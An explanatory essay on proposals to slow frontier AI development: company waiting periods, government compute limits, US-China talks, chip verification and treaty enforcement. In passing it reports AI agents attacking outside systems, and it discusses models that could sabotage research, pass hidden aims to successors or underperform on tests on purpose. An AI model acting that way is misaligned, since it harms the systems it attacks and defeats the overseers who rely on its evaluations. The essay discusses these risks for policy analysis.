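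In June, the Trump administration banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that the administration had to use export control laws because the country has no safety laws specific to AI. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then released in stages. These measures limited who could use finished models, but not how fast the companies developed new ones.

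On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with Trump that he called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei signed but called it only "a start".

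The accord therefore supports part of Amodei's first step but relies on the companies to police themselves. On the day they signed it, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, OpenAI needed someone with the power to act on the warnings at least as much as it needed more people giving them.

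### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 with five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
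- The government would pace the most capable models.

The speed limit is the newest part. AI companies have long used AI for routine work such as writing code that filters training data, so banning all use of AI in AI research would be impractical. Amodei wants to prevent the opposite extreme, in which each model builds its successor and no person intervenes or understands the process.

The proposed solution is a waiting period. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities couldn't use it to improve later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Under the other principles, evaluators inside the company could check how it was using the model, and the government could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part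 2”*, supports giving the government this power but expects disputes, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). If a model finished training on March 1, researchers could test it and study its faults immediately, but until March 15 they would have to use an older model to help build its successor.

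No law requires Anthropic to keep this promise. Embedded evaluators could review records of how employees used the model, but Anthropic could end the experiment at any time.

A company could also evade the wording. It could release many small improvements and decide that none advanced the frontier. It could use a model before training officially ended, or describe research as safety work even though it also made models more capable. An evaluator would have to judge each project's purpose, which is harder than checking a date.

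### How much time would a waiting period add?

A waiting period of W days delays the next model by less than W days, because researchers keep working with the old model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, and the wait ends before the next model is finished, the delay is:

W × (1 − 1/k)

Suppose each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did, and a new one normally arrives every 70 days, about the gap between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. A 14-day wait would lengthen that interval to about 75 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 100 days.

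Lifland used a much more detailed model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay the arrival of an AI that can fully automate AI research and of one that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table compares Lifland's median estimates with the results of the simple formula for six generations of models.

| Waiting period | Total delay by the formula | Lifland's estimate for the first milestone | Lifland's estimate for the second milestone |
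|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 4–6 months | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The close match depends partly on the assumption that each model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the figure were only 1.2, the formula would give two weeks for the 14-day wait. Lifland's figures are also very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which Lifland considers generous.

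Häggström calculates more simply that if six more generations lead to an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, six 14-day waits add 84 days. This is the most time the policy could add, because it assumes all progress stops during each wait. Häggström considers even that far too little, and compares the policy to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

The 14-day version may be more useful as practice. Before a longer wait becomes necessary, Anthropic can find out whether its staff can separate safety work from capability work, and whether anyone notices violations.

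### Four limits that a government could set

In August, before either of Amodei's essays, Lifland and colleagues published four options for the US government to impose pacing. They thought the government could do this immediately with almost no preparation, although preparation would make pacing less burdensome and more effective. They would start with the simplest option and move toward the harder ones, using either the second or the third but not both.

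| Option | What it limits | Example | How auditors would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones | 100% of computing power goes to running models for customers | Check what the company's computers are doing |
| 2. Minimum shares of computing power | Computing power left for capability research | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | Inspect the company's use of computing power and test its models |
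| 3. Limit on AI researchers | Capability of the AI used in AI research | Only models that finished training nine months ago | Inspect which models the company uses for research |
| 4. Maximum risk | Estimated danger from the company's AI | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Have outside assessors judge the risk |

The pause is the easiest to check because a large training run uses a lot of computing power for a long time. A company might still hide such a run by renting computers through another firm, or by counting a friendly company as a customer and letting it do the training. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until a better rule is ready.

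The second option would leave at most 5% of computing power for capability research. In Gan's model of pauses, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it uses, so a cut from the usual 50% to 5% would slow research to about 32% of its normal speed.

Auditors might struggle to decide what counts as safety research, so Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% share. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would have to give its discoveries to its rivals. But it could still look for better algorithms with the remaining 5%, and that amount would grow as it bought more chips. The government would therefore measure how capable the models were and tighten the shares if progress was too fast. Keeping the test questions private would make it harder to train a model for the test, but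 it wouldn't help if the model deliberately did badly.

The third option's example wait of nine months is about 20 times as long as Anthropic's. Lifland and colleagues think this option would lengthen the takeoff and delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or pass its own aims to the next model. A company could get around it by using its newest model to train an old one, or to write better tools for the old one. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat any improved version of an old model as new.

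The fourth option would limit the danger directly. It would let a company advance quickly if it had strong evidence of safety, and would give competitors a reason to agree on safer methods even if those were ten times less efficient. But a company that stayed just below a limit of 1% a month for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Assessors could also reach very different estimates, so companies would look for lenient assessors, and Lifland and colleagues warn that a hostile or incompetent government could misuse such subjective judgments.

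Amodei's fifth principle resembles this last option. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland disagrees and would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. In August, Lifland and colleagues had called the risk limit their best guess at an ideal system, but by December the AI Futures Project was arguing against using such safety judgments to set the pace for now.

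For the near future, the case for limiting computing power seems stronger than the case for rules based on capability or risk, because auditors can count chips and tests are becoming a less reliable guide to how models behave. The main weakness of a computing limit is that it could miss brain-like AGI if Byrnes is right about it, which the other rules could in principle cover.

### Would a slowdown help China?

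A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, but Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies partly depend on American progress. They can distill American models, which means training their own models on the answers, and they can steal algorithms or entire models, so they would have less to copy if American companies made less progress.

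How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If Chinese companies make 12 months' worth, the lead shrinks to two months. But if half of China's progress comes from copying and that half also slows to half speed, Chinese companies make nine months' worth, and the lead shrinks only to five months.

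These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the share that comes from copying. The benefit would also fade as the lead shrank, since a company that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

Amodei would combine pacing with strict controls on exports to China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills intended to restrain China in other ways and thinks the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei thinks American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

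Lifland thinks that isn't enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. On this view, the US should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Whether the US can safely slow down alone therefore depends on both how long alignment will take and what China does. If a few months of careful work would solve the main problems, the American lead might be long enough.

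### What companies had slowed by December 2026

Anthropic has announced the clearest delays. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei, its CEO, said no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. It had announced Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

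Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Both may be right. A company can lose customers by releasing a product late, but its other research continues while the training run is delayed, so its next model can start from better methods.

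OpenAI has made fewer changes that outsiders can see. Altman told Fortune in September that company officials had discussed pausing tests to make the technology safer, and that OpenAI would delay going public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. But at the end of that month, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. It had earlier released GPT-5.6 in stages because the White House asked it to.

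Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA) and criticizes Amodei for not adopting even the 60-to-90-day wait without guarantees from competitors.

Amodei thinks Anthropic can do more good by staying in the race and setting an example. Amodei says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence, and considers Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

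## Could countries slow down together?

A country that is ahead can slow down alone and use its lead for safety work, but once the lead is gone it has to speed up again or fall behind. Countries that slowed down together could take longer, because none would fall behind the others. They would have to agree on what to limit, how to detect cheating and when to lift the limits.

Proposals for countries to slow down together have become much more detailed since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked only for a temporary pause in an open letter. In October 2025, the institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which Bengio and many others signed. The next month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature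 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | When the limit would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Names no inspector, but asks for a pause that others can verify | After at least six months |
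| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Doesn't specify | When scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Size of training runs, and research that leads toward superintelligence | Member countries, by tracking chips and checking their use | When development can continue without the danger |
| AI 2040 | Capability of new models, with a ceiling that rises over time | The US and China, by auditing each other's data centers | In stages, with superintelligence in 2040 |

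MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposed treaty argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. A coalition led by the US and China would therefore cap the number of calculations in any training run, though people could keep using today's AI. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. For example, researchers might have to stop looking for ways to train large models on many small, scattered computers, because inspectors would struggle to find the computers. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body to enforce such rules, but acknowledges that the body would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

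In AI 2040, the US and China first stop all training of new models. After long negotiations, they let companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba resume, but only in data centers that both governments audit. Both countries then raise the limit on capability together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant people. Alexander, who wrote some of AI 2040, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people could still confine such AIs to secure data centers, which they couldn't do with a superintelligence. The AIs would work on alignment there, under constant monitoring, before anyone built something smarter.

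### Red lights and green lights

Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" to mean halting progress and "green-lighting" to mean approving further steps once they are safe. MIRI's treaty mostly involves red-lighting, while AI 2040 needs both.

Within one country, a regulator can give both signals. Suppose a company wants to train a more capable model. It submits a safety case, a detailed argument that the training will be safe. The safety case may reveal how the company's newest methods work, so the regulator keeps those methods secret from other companies. It then approves or rejects the plan. Carlsmith compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build them.

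Reviewing safety cases is much harder between rival countries. If an American company sent its safety case to an international body, some of the staff might be Chinese or secretly working for China, so the US government would have to assume that the methods would leak. If China also had a hidden project, the leak would speed it up, and each approval would shorten the time the agreement could safely last. A halt on training requires less trust, because an inspector can check whether a data center is training a model without learning how to train a better one.

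Countries could avoid the problem by sharing their methods openly, which AI 2040 proposes as "Total Research Transparency". Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios for *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights." *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the benefit: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." The weights would stay private because a hidden project could use a capable model to do its research. In AI 2040's default forecast, it takes only two months to get from an AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence.

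Carlsmith doubts that national security officials would accept this. The leading country would have to give up its lead in algorithms, whereas a freeze would leave each country where it is. Carlsmith suggests that AI might help check safety cases without exposing secrets, or that countries might find neutral evaluators, but nobody has shown that either would work.

A permanent red light would avoid the need to share secrets, but it might not last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's warning that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and set off another race. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely two years. The scenario favors gradual progress in the expectation that the agreement would be fragile and that researchers could safely learn from stronger models. A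 full halt would be preferable if the agreement were stable and stronger models added more danger than insight. According to the scenario, the best plans for a halt would also let development resume after several years, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to do at first.

### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

Advanced AI chips are hard to make and hard to hide in large numbers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The largest data centers also use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

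*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to keep track of chips. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Countries could start doing this immediately. Alternatively, the chips could report their own locations. Inspectors would also need to check what the chips were doing and search for any that a country hadn't declared. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could find 98.5% of existing chips by following customer records and looking for large data centers.

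An algorithm is a set of instructions, which a researcher can copy in seconds or carry in their head. Governments would have to watch researchers closely all over the world to be sure that nobody was improving algorithms. Carlsmith finds this surveillance much scarier than the inspection of data centers. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limiting chips would slow their progress but wouldn't stop it.

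An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. There is good reason to agree with the expert, because better algorithms can make a few chips as dangerous as many used to be.

### How long a limit on chips would last

Suppose an agreement caps the computing power of every project, and a hidden cluster has a hundredth of the permitted amount. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after about 4.2 years the cluster will be able to do as much as a project at the cap could when the agreement began.

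In general, if the hidden cluster has a fraction f of the permitted computing power and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, it catches up after this many years:

ln(1/f) / ln(g)

| Hidden share of the permitted computing power | Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |
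| 1% | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 0.1% | 17 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

The middle column is close to the recent pace of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues (2024), cited by Carlsmith, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes algorithms about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, so a cluster with a hundredth of the permitted computing power could take from 2.8 to 7.8 years to catch up. An agreement would probably slow this progress by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, but AI that did research could speed it up.

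The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that a country that hid 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. But if the limit equaled the country's whole stock of chips and algorithms kept improving threefold each year, after ten years the hidden chips could do nearly 900 times as much work as the limit originally allowed. The estimate therefore requires either much slower progress or a danger point far above the original limit. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

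Governments could tighten the limit as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to cut the permitted computing power by two-thirds every year to keep capability constant. A limit that started at 100,000 chips would fall to about 1,200 after four years and to two after ten. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary university computers. If somebody discovered a method that needed few chips from the start, as Byrnes expects, the limit would fail sooner.

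Carlsmith nevertheless thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophically dangerous AI for at least a few years, and possibly considerably longer. Those would be the most valuable years for alignment research. Carlsmith considers algorithmic progress a serious and potentially fatal obstacle to a halt of several decades. The ban on dangerous research in MIRI's proposed treaty addresses that obstacle directly, but it would be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to enforce.

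### If a country leaves the agreement

A country might expel the inspectors and start racing openly. Carlsmith thinks other countries might need to be able to attack its data centers, through computer networks or by military force. The threat of attack could discourage cheating, but it could also lead to a war between great powers.

AI 2040 proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centers in Canada, and the US would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, American and Canadian forces could quickly seize the Chinese data centers, so China would destroy its chips first. The US would do the same in Mongolia. Neither country could then use those chips to race.

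If the destruction failed, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the scenario, argues that building the extra data centers is a good idea only if faster progress has large benefits, inspectors can reliably check how the data centers are used, and the destruction works. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be only 51%.

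### How restraint could make things worse

Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve AI models without owning any, but no neutral body has comparable authority over the US and China. Governments might therefore merge their research into one project, or a powerful country might impose the rules on everyone else. Whoever controlled that project or country could abuse its power.

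Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing their decisions and making their powers expire unless governments renew them. An unrestricted race could also concentrate power in whichever company or country won it. AI 2040 tries to avoid concentrating power either way by letting several companies in different countries advance together. One commenter on the announcement expected politicians to take over the companies if their government took superintelligence seriously. A takeover would make the plan much less effective at spreading power.

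A joint slowdown could also help authoritarian countries catch up. In AI 2040, China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. That makes China's agreement more plausible but the deal less attractive to the US. Carlsmith summarizes a different approach that Amodei proposed in 2024. A coalition of democracies would build a lead in AI and a military advantage, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted its rules. But this requires the democracies to race first, and it would concentrate power in their hands.

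How much of its lead a country should give up depends on how likely it is to lose control of AI. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, and the country gains only a better position if humanity survives. Few countries should accept that, but as in other race models, rushing can become the better choice if the rival is going to rush anyway. Carlsmith also thinks the danger of permanent authoritarian rule is too serious to ignore.

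Badly designed restraint could backfire. *We're Not Ready* considers a temporary ban on large training runs, during which a compute overhang builds up. If people then decided that the ban's supporters had "cried wolf", the ban might give way to extremely fast progress and a fiercer international race. Rules that relied on honesty could also drive cautious people out of AI while reckless ones continued. Carlsmith would reduce these risks by setting conditions for each new level of capability instead of relying on a single pause that either holds or collapses.

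Delay also does harm, because people keep dying and other dangers continue in the meantime, as in Bostrom's models. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

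For the same reason, Carlsmith objects to keeping a ban until there is a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts. The 2025 statement's requirement of broad scientific consensus is less strict, but it doesn't account for how dangerous the world might become in the meantime. The decision to end the delay should depend on how the remaining risk from AI compares with the risk of waiting longer.

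### Preparing the brakes before using them

Building the ability to slow AI development, as Carlsmith recommends, wouldn't commit governments to using it. If the danger turned out to be small, they would have wasted only some money and effort.

Preparation has to start early because some of the technology doesn't exist yet. Alexander expects that the tools for monitoring data centers under Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. If they take two years, and clear evidence of danger appears 18 months before somebody can build superintelligence, governments that wait for that evidence before starting work will finish six months too late.

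IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capability and to prepare verification measures. In the same list, it calls for enough electricity and data centers to keep the US ahead in AI. A government can therefore prepare for a slowdown while still competing.

Having the tools wouldn't make countries willing to use them, and many people dismiss an agreement between the US and China as impossible. Carlsmith thinks attitudes could change quickly once AI begins to transform people's lives, and warns that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If each country assumes that the other will cheat, neither will make a serious offer. Carlsmith still opposes giving up technical safety research to campaign for a ban, because the main value of any delay would be the research people did during it.

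### What the US and China have agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term. China's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), instead calls the talks an "AI Dialogue".

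Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

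On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also wanted the countries to keep competing. The next talks were due to take place alongside a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

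Shared testing methods could eventually help with green-lighting, since both countries would have to agree on what counts as safe. The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI attacked foreign computers without its makers' approval, the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But it wouldn't reveal a secret training run. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
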